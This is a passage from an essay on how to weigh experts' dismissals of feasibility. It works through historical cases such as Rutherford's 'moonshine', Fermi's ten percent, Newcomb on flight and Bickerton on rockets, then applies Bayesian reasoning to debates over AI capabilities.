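# Why experts fail to foresee feasible mechanisms, and how to weigh their dismissals of AI capabilities

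## What it means to say that something cannot be done

Governments, investors and newspapers often ask scientists whether a proposed technology could work, and sometimes the scientists say no. Few people remember these answers unless they prove wrong. In the best-known case, in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of drawing power from atoms "moonshine", and by most accounts Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Since the 2010s, writers on artificial intelligence have used this episode and a few like it to answer experts who say that AI systems will never do some dangerous thing, or won't for a very long time. Anyone who has to act on such a claim needs to know how much weight to give it.

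A *mechanism* is a causal arrangement that would produce a given effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. A *route* is one way to achieve an effect, and an effect may have several routes. A *denial* is an expert's statement that something cannot be done, or cannot be done within a stated time. A *capability dismissal* is a denial about something an AI system might do.

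### No known mechanism, and no mechanism

In conversation, experts tend to say "that's not possible" both when they know of no mechanism and when they know there is none. In the first case, the expert has looked, perhaps for a minute and perhaps for thirty years, and has found nothing that would work. Knowing there is no mechanism requires a reason that holds even for arrangements the expert has never considered. Physicists have such a reason for ruling out perpetual motion, because the conservation of energy applies to every machine anyone could design.

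In April 2020, for example, the World Health Organization responded to proposals for "immunity passports" by saying there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from catching it again. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that this statement could mean two things. Scientists might have looked for immunity and not found it, in which case there probably was none, or they might not have looked yet, in which case nobody knew. Many people probably took it to mean that scientists had looked and found no immunity, although the WHO never claimed that.

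British ministers had publicly taken the same step during the outbreak of BSE (mad cow disease). According to the official inquiry's report, as quoted by the BBC, the refrain whenever the public grew worried was that there was "no evidence that BSE is transmissible to humans" and that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that a new strain of the human brain disease CJD had emerged, probably from infected beef. The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that officials had not concealed the growing knowledge about the disease, but had never told the public that the perceived chance of transmission to humans had changed.

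Listeners make this slide partly because it usually serves them well. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) had 14 undergraduates read short scenarios and rate how likely some event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one, they judged whether a niece who had seen an oriole and a starling had ever seen a robin. The average rating was 1.26. When students were also told that the person could not remember any such event, the average fell to −0.78. It was −0.10 if that person was a novice in the subject and −1.46 if the person was an expert. The students sensibly reasoned that an expert would know if the event had happened.

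That small experiment was about memory, and its logic does not carry over to inventions. A bird-lover who had seen a robin would remember it, but no amount of physics lets a physicist remember a machine that nobody has designed. Yet a listener may give the same extra weight to the physicist's failure to think of one, and the physicist may make a similar mistake himself. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* lists several accounts of how children judge whether something is possible. In one, they try to identify a causal mechanism that could bring it about. If adults do something similar, failing to find a mechanism will feel much like discovering that the thing is impossible.

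### One working route is enough

An expert who says that an effect cannot be achieved is claiming that every possible route to it fails. A single working route refutes this claim. To establish it, the expert has to rule out the routes people have proposed and also those that nobody has proposed yet.

An expert can try to show that something cannot be done in two ways. One is to find a constraint that rules out every route at once, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion. The other is to list the routes and rule them out one at a time. This is an *eliminative inference*, and it is only as reliable as the list is complete. A time limit makes the claim easier to support, because "not in the next five years" has to cover only what somebody could finish in five years, and a person who knows what the laboratories are working on may have a fair idea of that.

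The computer scientist Stuart Russell used this asymmetry against AI researchers. In 2016 a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, complained that the report gave no argument for this, and asked what evidence there could be "that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". This is a good question, but it challenges only the claim that such robots are probably impossible. The claim that they are not on the horizon applies to a limited, though vague, period, so it can be defended without considering every possible arrangement of atoms.

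The asymmetry also has no bearing on probability. Anyone can defend any fantasy by saying that some unknown route to it might exist, and for many fantasies none does. Anyone who claims that something is possible still needs to give either a route or a reason to expect one. Russell has a reason, since the brain is an arrangement of atoms and it would be odd if evolution had happened on the best one. That argument supports the possibility of superhuman AI, but not any particular date for it.

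### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had campaigned for space flight while astronomers laughed at it, made the classic attempt to classify mistaken claims that something is impossible. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, a pair of chapters in *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke (1962) distinguished a *failure of nerve* from a *failure of imagination*. In a failure of nerve, the relevant facts are available, but the expert refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the available facts, but a decisive fact is still undiscovered and the expert does not consider that it might exist.

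Clarke's most serious example of a failure of nerve is Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee, about rockets that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles, "I don't think anyone in the world knows how to do such a thing". He went straight from this lack of a known mechanism to saying he felt confident that it would not happen for a very long time. Clarke points out that the calculation was easy. The bomb weighed about five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. American planners largely dropped long-range rockets for almost five years. Soviet engineers did the same calculation and built the 200-ton rocket, which later gave them their lead in space.

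Clarke illustrates failed imagination with the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. No instrument Comte knew of could have revealed it, but within half a century of his death astronomers were using the spectroscope to determine the composition of stars from their light. Clarke does not blame Comte, because he thinks nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. He puts Rutherford in the same class, since nobody had yet discovered uranium fission when Rutherford spoke.

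Clarke's two classes of failure overlap a little. He counts the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the twentieth century that practical flying machines were impossible, as a failure of nerve, but then explains that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics, which sounds more like ignorance than cowardice. The distinction is still useful to someone facing a denial today, because the two failures call for different checks. If an expert is ignoring available facts, those facts are in print somewhere, as Robert Goddard's work on rockets was throughout the 1930s, and a patient outsider can find them. But if nobody has discovered the relevant fact, the outsider can only allow some probability that it exists.

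Clarke is better known for the law he drew from these stories, which says that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" "is almost certainly right" when he calls something possible and "is very probably wrong" when he calls something impossible. Clarke defines "elderly" in physics as over thirty. The law is a quip, and he doesn't count the denials that held up.

### The same history in arguments about AI

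The law has also come up in the AI debate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by the blogger Scott Alexander, half-jokingly argued that Clarke would recommend listening to Russell, who was only 58 but more than distinguished enough, because he had called superintelligent AI possible. Alexander was using the safer half of the law, which covers scientists who say that something is possible.

Russell himself had reached for Rutherford several years earlier. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that the gap between an authority's declaration that something is impossible and the idea that makes it possible may be a matter of hours. He was careful about what followed. None of this proved that AI would be the end of the world, he wrote, and nobody needed a proof, only a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. (Skeptics have since asked for a good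 deal more than that, down to a step-by-step account of the catastrophe.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the feeling of not seeing how to do something carries almost no information about when it will be done. Wilbur Wright reportedly told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Within a few years, Wright had flown and Fermi had produced a chain reaction. Yudkowsky's explanation is that "I don't see how to do the thing" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. He does not claim that "fifty years" means "soon", since people also said it when it was true.

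With Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky later put the point more briefly. Not knowing when AI will arrive, they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online supplement, is different from knowing that it is a long way off. Szilard could warn the American government about atomic weapons in 1939 and still could not have told it that the first one was six years away. (Wright's fifty years have become a thousand on this page, a sign of how loosely these stories travel.)

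*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, another page of the supplement, argues that nobody could have built an atomic bomb without understanding how it worked, so physicists' confusion about the basic properties of matter provided some safety while it lasted. AI differs from the older cases because companies train systems whose inner workings they do not understand. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about this, "we know of no mechanism" is weaker evidence in AI than it was in nuclear physics, because a developer can produce an ability before discovering the mechanism, or without ever discovering it.

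The philosopher Toby Ord draws the most limited conclusion. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, he warns against asserting that a technology is impossible or too distant to matter. In a passage quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020), he writes that a confident denouncement from eminent scientists gives us grounds to doubt a technology "but not to bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that". Ord thus accepts the denial as evidence, but he objects to treating it as sufficient when being wrong would do very great harm. Aird agrees with the claim but notes that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all rely on the same few episodes, which are less clear than they look and were probably chosen because they fit the claim.

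### A denial as evidence

A little probability clarifies the disagreement between Clarke's law and Ord's sentence. Downey's *Absence of Evidence* defines an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative, and as evidence against it if it is less likely. An expert's failure to find a route can therefore be real evidence that there is none. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, make the same case for arguments from ignorance in general. Some of these arguments are legitimate, and the silly textbook examples are just weak ones.

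How weak or strong a particular one is depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let F be the claim that a thing is feasible and D the event that an expert denies it. Bayes's rule gives the probability of F after the denial as P(F) × P(D | F) / P(D), and the probability of not-F in the same way. Dividing one by the other removes P(D) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

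P(F | D) / P(not F | D) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(D | F) / P(D | not F)]

In words, the odds after the denial equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device seems to have a 20% chance of being feasible, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that experts in the field call 90% of infeasible devices infeasible, but also 30% of feasible ones. If an expert calls this device infeasible, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The odds fall to 1 to 12, which is a probability of 1/13, or just under 8%. This illustrates Ord's position: the denial should greatly lower a sensible listener's estimate, but few people would board an aircraft with an 8% chance of crashing.

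Everything now turns on how often experts of this sort deny things that are feasible:

| What lies behind the denial | Feasible things denied | Infeasible things denied | Likelihood ratio | Chance of feasibility afterwards (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint that binds every route | 1% | 90% | 1/90 | about 0.3% |
| A search through the routes the expert knows | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | about 8% |
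| "I don't see how", said equally often either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

Yudkowsky's argument about timing in effect puts most AI forecasts in the bottom row, with "soon" in place of "feasible". A second expert's denial does not automatically justify another factor of one third, because two people who learned from the same textbooks are likely to miss the same route.

Clarke's law looks implausible on this analysis. If a device starts with a 20% chance of being feasible, an expert denial can raise that to 90% only if experts are 36 times as likely to deny a feasible thing as an infeasible one. An investor could then get rich by funding whatever they rejected. Otherwise, the law holds only if we were already nearly sure the device was feasible.

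In practice, most of the work is estimating the percentages. The first steps are to establish exactly what the expert denied, look for what the denial left out, and check how often denials of that kind have held up. The next steps are to allow for mechanisms nobody has thought of, make a comparison with the record on AI, and decide what to do.

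## Establishing exactly what was denied

People who repeat a denial tend to keep the verdict and drop its conditions. Before weighing a denial, it helps to restate it with four things specified: the effect the expert means (the object), the way of producing it (the route), the date, and the probability. The original often supplies only one or two of these. Rutherford's "moonshine" is a good denial to practise on because several people wrote it down and their versions differ.

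### What Rutherford told the British Association

On 11 September 1933 in Leicester, Rutherford opened a discussion of transmutation, the turning of one element into another by changing its nucleus. A year earlier, his Cambridge colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of accelerated protons, and the press had overreacted. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, the newspaper Reynolds's announced, "on the authority of Lord Rutherford", that the electrical power available to mankind might be "multiplied 160 times". So Rutherford was trying to dispel a specific hope, that splitting nuclei would provide power.

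The fullest short version of Rutherford's remarks appeared in the London *Times* the next day and is reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. Rutherford granted that "in these processes" one might get much more energy than the proton supplied, but said that on average nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way". Anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms, he said, was talking moonshine. *Nature*, in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), cut the warning to one sentence about "sources of power in atomic transmutations". Within two days, the reference to a particular method had disappeared from a cabled report in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, *Marsh of Science* (1933), which told readers that experiments had proved to be moonshine all hopes that splitting the atom "would release the mighty energy of Nature".

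The wider versions were not all journalists' work. The editors' notes to Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, quote a passage from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography in which Rutherford says that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". That sentence specifies no method and sets no time limit. An American newspaper version was narrower, limiting the claim to present means and present knowledge. Nobody can now say for certain which of these Rutherford meant, but we can ask which of them his evidence supported.

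### The energy balance

The narrow claim rests on arithmetic that anyone can redo. A hydrogen atom and a lithium-7 atom together weigh slightly more than the two helium atoms they turn into. In atomic mass units:

before: 1.00783 + 7.01600 = 8.02383

after: 2 × 4.00260 = 8.00520

The missing 0.0186 units become energy. One unit is equivalent to 931.5 MeV (million electronvolts, the usual measure of energy in nuclear physics), so each split releases about 17 MeV. A proton of only 0.12 MeV could cause a split, so one successful hit released roughly 144 times the proton's energy. The 160 in Reynolds's probably came from a similar calculation.

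However, nearly every proton missed. Newspapers at the time reported that it took several million protons to split one nucleus. If it took five million, the beam used 5,000,000 × 0.12 = 600,000 MeV to release 17 MeV, or about 35,000 times as much energy as it got back. To break even, one proton in 144 would have had to hit. Nuclei are tiny and repel protons, since both carry positive charge, and a proton passing through matter loses its energy to electrons. Raising the voltage improves the hit rate, but each proton then takes more energy to accelerate. *Advent calendar #23* calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in this context and compares the scheme to making antimatter at a particle accelerator to fuel an engine.

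None of this applies to neutrons. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and electrons hardly slow it down. In a large enough lump of material, it moves around until a nucleus absorbs it. If each absorption releases two neutrons, the experimenter no longer has to supply any. One neutron becomes two, then four, and after eighty doublings there are about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

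Rutherford knew about neutrons, which his own laboratory had discovered the year before. *Atomic Transmutation* predicts, in its account of his talk, that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research", but does not mention it as a source of power. Nothing else in the session pointed towards uranium either, since Mark Oliphant reported there that heavy elements hardly broke up at all under the beams he had tried. Rutherford could therefore support the claim that bombarding light elements with accelerated protons would not yield net energy. He could be nearly certain of that, and he was right, but the calculation gave him no grounds for "not likely ever".

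### What Szilard had, and what he lacked

By Szilard's account, he read Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and walked around London thinking about it. He was crossing the street at a traffic light when it occurred to him that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction, given a large enough mass. He did not see how to find such an element or what experiments to do. He gives no date for the idea, though popular accounts place it on the morning after the speech.

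In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. His first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to split into two helium nuclei and a neutron, perhaps with only a slight disturbance. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. In spring 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction. The application included an early treatment of critical mass and named uranium and thorium as elements unstable enough to be worth considering. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test all ninety-two elements one by one, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though perhaps in Russia.

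In 1938 Szilard spent two weeks studying indium's odd behaviour under neutrons and found an ordinary explanation. On 21 December he then wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium breaks up when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January, saw at once that the fragments should emit neutrons, and on 26 January cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

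This history makes the "next morning" story a poor guide to how quickly a denial can be proved wrong. For more than five years after Szilard's idea at the traffic light, a fair-minded physicist could have said that nobody knew of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard would have had to agree. In the week before Christmas 1938, even Szilard, who had the most reason to hope, would have sounded discouraging. He could honestly have reported only that several candidates had failed, but a listener could easily have concluded that no element would work.

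In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird finds Rutherford's error less surprising because his confident denial annoyed Szilard into looking for a way round it, and so helped to bring about its own refutation. A commenter replied that this makes matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off the discovery, and if dismissals regularly had that effect, expert forecasts would be wrong most often where it matters most. Aird partly agreed. Neither argument requires the effect to be common, and one case cannot show that it is.

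### Whether Rutherford meant it

The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a way to atomic energy, and that his negative statements were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a dreadful new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* lends this motive some support, saying Rutherford feared that the energy of the nucleus might be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

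A reader of the blog objected that most scientists are too ambitious to withhold a great discovery. That may be true, but Szilard hid his patent and in 1939 pleaded with colleagues in three countries to publish nothing, so such secrecy was not unknown among nuclear physicists. Still, a scientist can fear a discovery without following a policy of concealing it. Rutherford also had an ordinary professional reason to dismiss stories like the one in Reynolds's.

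The suggestion matters to a listener even if it is false. Toby Ord mentions it in a footnote to *The Precipice* and concludes that the point would stand anyway, because the public assertions of leading authorities were still not to be trusted. Aird thinks this goes too far, since the lesson would then apply only when the speaker might have something to hide. Aird seems right. If Jenkin is correct, Rutherford would have said "moonshine" whether or not he thought atomic power feasible, so the likelihood ratio of his statement would be close to one and a listener should have ignored it. We can't infer from this how well Rutherford or other physicists could forecast, but it is a reason to ask, of any public denial, whether the speaker would say the same in private.

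### Fermi's ten percent

Enrico Fermi put a number on his "remote possibility" only because a colleague asked for one. Szilard recounted the exchange on tape some twenty years later. Early in 1939, soon after the news of fission, he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that the subject ought to stay secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and added that he would get excited about a ten percent chance of dying from pneumonia.

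Fermi gave a ten percent chance to a chain reaction (object) by way of neutrons from the fission of uranium (route), and he gave no date. Writers on AI risk usually say he was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which sounds much more foolish and omits the route. If uranium had emitted no neutrons, Szilard could have gone back to looking for a chain reaction in other elements.

Szilard and Walter Zinn soon resolved the first part of Fermi's doubt. On 3 March 1939, using rented radium and a block of beryllium, they detected the neutrons in one afternoon. A team directed by Fermi did not achieve the chain reaction until December 1942.

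*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of Soares and Yudkowsky's online supplement, uses the episode to argue that even a great expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that Fermi had no physical argument for thinking the idea nuts. But the page moves from the street crossing in 1933 to Fermi's office without mentioning the five years between or the discovery of fission. It also leaves out that, by Szilard's account, Fermi had already thought of the neutrons and the chain reaction himself and had talked about them at a meeting in Washington. He dismissed the idea after considering it because he thought it would probably fail.

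Some people defend Fermi by inventing good reasons for his doubt, such as the fact that the Earth had not already blown up. The page argues that such reasons should not impress anybody, because one can always find equally plausible arguments against things that are true. This is a fair warning against excuses made up afterwards, but it does not show that Fermi's estimate of ten percent was wrong. Even when someone's ten percent estimates are well calibrated, one in ten of those events will happen, and each time a critic could point out that the arguments led to a false conclusion.

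Aird's doubt about the story is that Fermi may have been well calibrated but unlucky, which only a larger, fairly drawn set of his predictions could settle. One commenter agreed that learning about the ten percent changed how the incident looked. Another answered that a correct forecast that leaves listeners with the wrong impression is in practice about as bad as a wrong one, and that Fermi's number in any case shows how little of the decisive information he had. Aird replied that bad wording and bad estimates have different remedies. If the expert's estimate is sound but the wording is bad, asking for a number, as Rabi did, solves at least part of the problem, though the vague word may already have done substantial damage. If the estimate itself is bad, a number may make things worse by giving people a precise figure to rely on.

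### How people read "remote" and "unlikely"

People can take the same phrase to mean very different odds. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described a case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the report took the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

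Later experiments found the same spread among ordinary readers. When David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from the UN climate panel's reports expressed, the answers differed widely from one another and from the panel's definitions. They also varied with what people already believed about climate change. Similarly, someone who fears a technology and someone who finds that fear silly can both accept the word "unlikely" but take it to mean different probabilities.

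American intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale, on which "remote" means 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" 5 to 20%, and "unlikely" 20 to 45%. Fermi's ten percent would count as "very unlikely". Someone who heard "remote" and assumed 3%, the middle of its band, would have put the risk at less than a third of Fermi's estimate.

### Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", and that two years later they were flying. His own account, given after he had become famous for flying, is the only source for the remark, and little is known about it beyond the date.

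Aird suggests three reasons this might not be a failed forecast. Wright may have made the story up because it flattered the achievement, he may have unknowingly embellished it over seven years, or he may really have said it, but in a moment of frustration. As a commenter pointed out, these are speculations and Aird has no evidence against the usual reading, but there is little evidence for the usual reading either. The third possibility fits best with the fact that Wright went on building gliders, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had expected no success until 1951.

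How much this matters depends on the use somebody makes of the story. As a sample of what experts predict in public, it is nearly worthless, since Wright said it once, to his brother. For Yudkowsky's point about how far off a problem can feel, a burst of frustration does just as well as a considered forecast. (It still has to have happened.)

### Five claims that sound alike

A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* complained that there are too many ways to decide that a failed prediction was not a serious one. The same complaint applies to all the restating above, since with enough care almost any expert comes out having been right about something. The protection is to restate a denial when it is made, before anyone knows the outcome, and if possible to ask the expert whether the restatement is fair. Usually it will turn out to be one of these:

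- Impossible: no arrangement of any kind would produce the effect. One working route, at any date, refutes this.
- Impossible by this route: proton beams will not pay back their energy. A different route leaves this claim true and makes it irrelevant.
- Not soon: men will not fly for fifty years. Only success before the date refutes it, and without a date nothing can.
- Not practical: the effect may occur, but never at a useful price. This depends on who is buying. Rutherford's doubt about commercial value, even if correct, would have been no comfort about a bomb, because a government at war does not need its explosions to make a profit.
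- Not yet shown: nobody has done it or found a way. This was true of the chain reaction until 1942, and it is compatible with every probability short of certainty.

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, which comes up in the same comment thread, is an example involving AI. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made it at a conference in March 2015. The Register reported that he said there could be a race of killer robots in the far future, and that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

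Ng had said that dangerous AI could happen, although people often quote this as though he had called it impossible. An argument that superhuman machines are physically possible therefore doesn't address his claim, which is that dangerous AI won't arrive soon. That claim leaves most details unspecified. He refers to a film monster, so it is unclear what he thought about, say, a system that helps somebody attack a power grid. He doesn't describe a route by which dangerous AI might arrive. "Far future" might mean thirty years or three hundred, and he gives no probability that anything arrives earlier.

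Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars also implies that nobody can usefully work on the problem yet. Even if the danger isn't coming soon, that follows only if the preparations would take less time than the danger takes to arrive, and if people will be able to tell when to start. On Mars they will, because a colony has to exist before the planet can be crowded, and everyone would notice the colony. Ng's comparison assumes that AI will give an equally clear signal, which needs separate support. Someone who had to act on his remark would do well to ask him what Rabi asked Fermi, and then how much warning he expected.

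## Denials that ruled out only the familiar designs

An expert asked about an unfamiliar machine usually starts from the machines he knows. He shows, often correctly, that they would fail, and concludes that every machine would. It is easy to draw this mistaken conclusion from Rutherford's calculation about proton beams. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the same mistake about aeroplanes, the New Zealand professor A. W. Bickerton made it about space travel, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, made a version of it about the V-2 rocket. Enough of their reasoning survives to show which step failed.

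### Newcomb's law of size

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb told magazine readers that carrying even one man through the air would take "some new metal or some new force". He returned to the subject in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers first flew. He later reprinted much of that article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

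Both articles rely on the same geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb imagined a flyer small enough to fit in a watch-case and just able to carry a button. Suppose it weighs half as much as the button, so that its wings lift the weight of one and a half buttons. With every dimension doubled, the machine weighs as much as four buttons and its wings lift six, so it can carry two. With every dimension tripled, it weighs as much as thirteen and a half buttons, which is all its wings can lift, so it can carry nothing. Newcomb thought nature supported his argument, since most flying animals are insects and none is larger than the condor.

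The geometry is correct, and it still limits anyone who enlarges a machine and changes nothing else, including its speed. But lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can fly if it goes about 41% faster. Newcomb knew this. In the 1903 article he wrote that a flat plane moving fast enough would bear "any required weight". The extra speed does have a price, because the doubled machine needs about eleven times the power, and Newcomb reckoned that a doubled engine would give less than eight times. So any one model has a largest workable size. Newcomb never calculated that size, and nothing in the geometry makes it too small for a man. (Each square metre of a jumbo jet's wing carries roughly a hundred times as much as the Wrights' did, at a much higher speed.)

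Newcomb also objected that a pilot flying at speed could never stop without falling. He pictured a man flying at several hundred feet a second, but his example was a wing only ten feet square. The Wrights' machine had about five times that area and flew at about 45 feet a second. People were also already landing gliders. *Chanute Experiments* describes how the engineer Octave Chanute started with paper models, then dropped larger ones loaded with bricks from a house-top. He moved on to full-sized machines after Otto Lilienthal had shown in Germany that a man could glide. Clarke says Newcomb could also have read the published work of George Cayley and John Stringfellow.

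Newcomb's argument applied, at most, to enlarged copies of one machine, but he extended it to other designs despite having discussed the objection to doing so. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could escape the law by changing the model, in effect combining many small machines rather than enlarging one. Newcomb answered that this was "quite true" and that he limited the law to machines built on the same model. He joked about an excursion party carried by hummingbirds and asked how anyone would combine the forces. A few pages later he declared that "no possible combination of known substances", known machinery and known forces could carry men long distances through the air, and he thought this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

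He left other designs unexamined. He mentioned a toy that rises on whirling blades, thought a machine with two sets of sails turning in opposite directions would be the most promising kind, and said he did not know why more people hadn't tried it. He wrote of steam and electric power but not petrol engines, although Samuel Langley's aircraft, whose failure had prompted the article, had one.

Newcomb ruled out only flying machines built by "known" means, but the Wrights flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were known. His claim remained true a little longer because it was limited to "long distances". It reappeared in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* after Harry Atwood flew that route by aeroplane in 1911. Newcomb's prediction about airships was much more accurate. A balloon's lift grows in proportion to its volume, so he expected very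 large airships to do best, and builders later made them about as long as he had proposed.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, reasoned in the same way when aeroplanes were already flying. He calculated, in a passage quoted by Clarke, that if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take 470 horsepower. This is right for a given aeroplane, because the power needed to overcome air resistance grows as the cube of speed. Pickering concluded that, with the devices of the day, aeroplanes had no hope of racing against cars or trains. Designers then reduced the air resistance and built lighter engines, and aeroplanes were flying at 400 miles an hour before Pickering died in 1938.

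### Bickerton's gram of explosive

Bickerton, whom David Darling describes as a somewhat eccentric astronomer, had taught Rutherford in Christchurch. In 1926 he attacked "this foolish idea of shooting at the moon". An object needs a speed of about 7 miles (11.2 km) a second to escape the Earth's gravity. At that speed a gram of matter has 15,180 calories of energy, but a gram of nitroglycerin releases less than 1,500. The explosive had less than a tenth of the energy needed to escape, even with nothing to carry, so Bickerton judged the proposal "basically impossible".

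The figures are right. The mistake is in asking whether the explosive could lift itself off the Earth, when only the payload has to go. A rocket burns its fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind. If a rocket of mass m throws out a little gas backwards at speed u, the momentum of the gas and that of the rocket balance:

m × (gain in speed) = u × (mass of gas thrown out)

As the rocket gets lighter, each further kilogram of gas adds more speed than the last. Adding up all the gains, from the starting mass m₀ to the final mass m₁, gives the rocket equation:

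final speed = u × ln(m₀ / m₁), or m₀ / m₁ = e^(final speed / u)

Nothing here requires the exhaust to move as fast as the payload. A slower exhaust only means a heavier rocket:

| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Starting mass per ton that escapes | Propellant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen, roughly | 3 km/s | 42 tons | 97.6% |
| Bickerton's nitroglycerin in a perfect engine | 3.5 km/s | 24 tons | 96% |
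| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, roughly | 4.4 km/s | 13 tons | 92% |

The middle row uses Bickerton's own figure of 1,500 calories. Riding on 23 tons of nitroglycerin would be dangerous, and no engine turns all of its fuel's energy into motion. But by his figures a rocket could do it with a bit more than twice the energy that the payload carries away. The rest ends up in the exhaust.

The table leaves out the pull of gravity during the climb, air resistance, and the weight of tanks and engines. The tanks and engines alone would rule out a single rocket in the top row, because everything except the propellant would have to fit into 2.4% of its starting weight. Engineers solve this by stacking rockets and dropping each one when it is empty. With three stages that each add a third of the speed, each stage burns about 71% of what the rocket weighs when that stage ignites. If the stage's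 tanks and engine make up another 10%, the whole stack weighs about 150 tons for each ton that escapes, which is expensive but possible.

Bickerton may have been arguing only against a gun. An editor's note in one reprint of Clarke's chapter reads him that way, though Clarke himself treats the passage as an attack on rockets. The argument is fairly good against a gun, because a shell cannot outrun the gas that pushes it, and the gas from nitroglycerin expands too slowly to throw anything off the Earth. If Bickerton did mean a gun, he had refuted one route to the Moon, and his error was to dismiss the whole idea of getting there.

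He could have known about the other route. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had calculated the speeds of rockets burning hydrogen and oxygen, though few people outside Russia had heard of him. Robert Goddard's paper, published by the Smithsonian Institution in 1919, was easier to find, and Hermann Oberth had published a treatise on rocket flight between planets in 1923. Goddard also built rockets, and on 16 March 1926, according to the Australian Space Agency (2026), he launched one that burned petrol and liquid oxygen. It climbed about 12.5 metres and flew for 2.5 seconds.

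### Campbell's million tons

By the 1930s Newcomb's mistake had become an argument for rockets. In a 1935 book on rockets, P. E. Cleator asked readers to remember that experts had once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. The astronomer Richard Woolley, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that the analogy might mislead and called the whole scheme "essentially impracticable". Woolley was right that Newcomb's error about aeroplanes proved nothing about rockets, but somebody still had to calculate whether a rocket could work.

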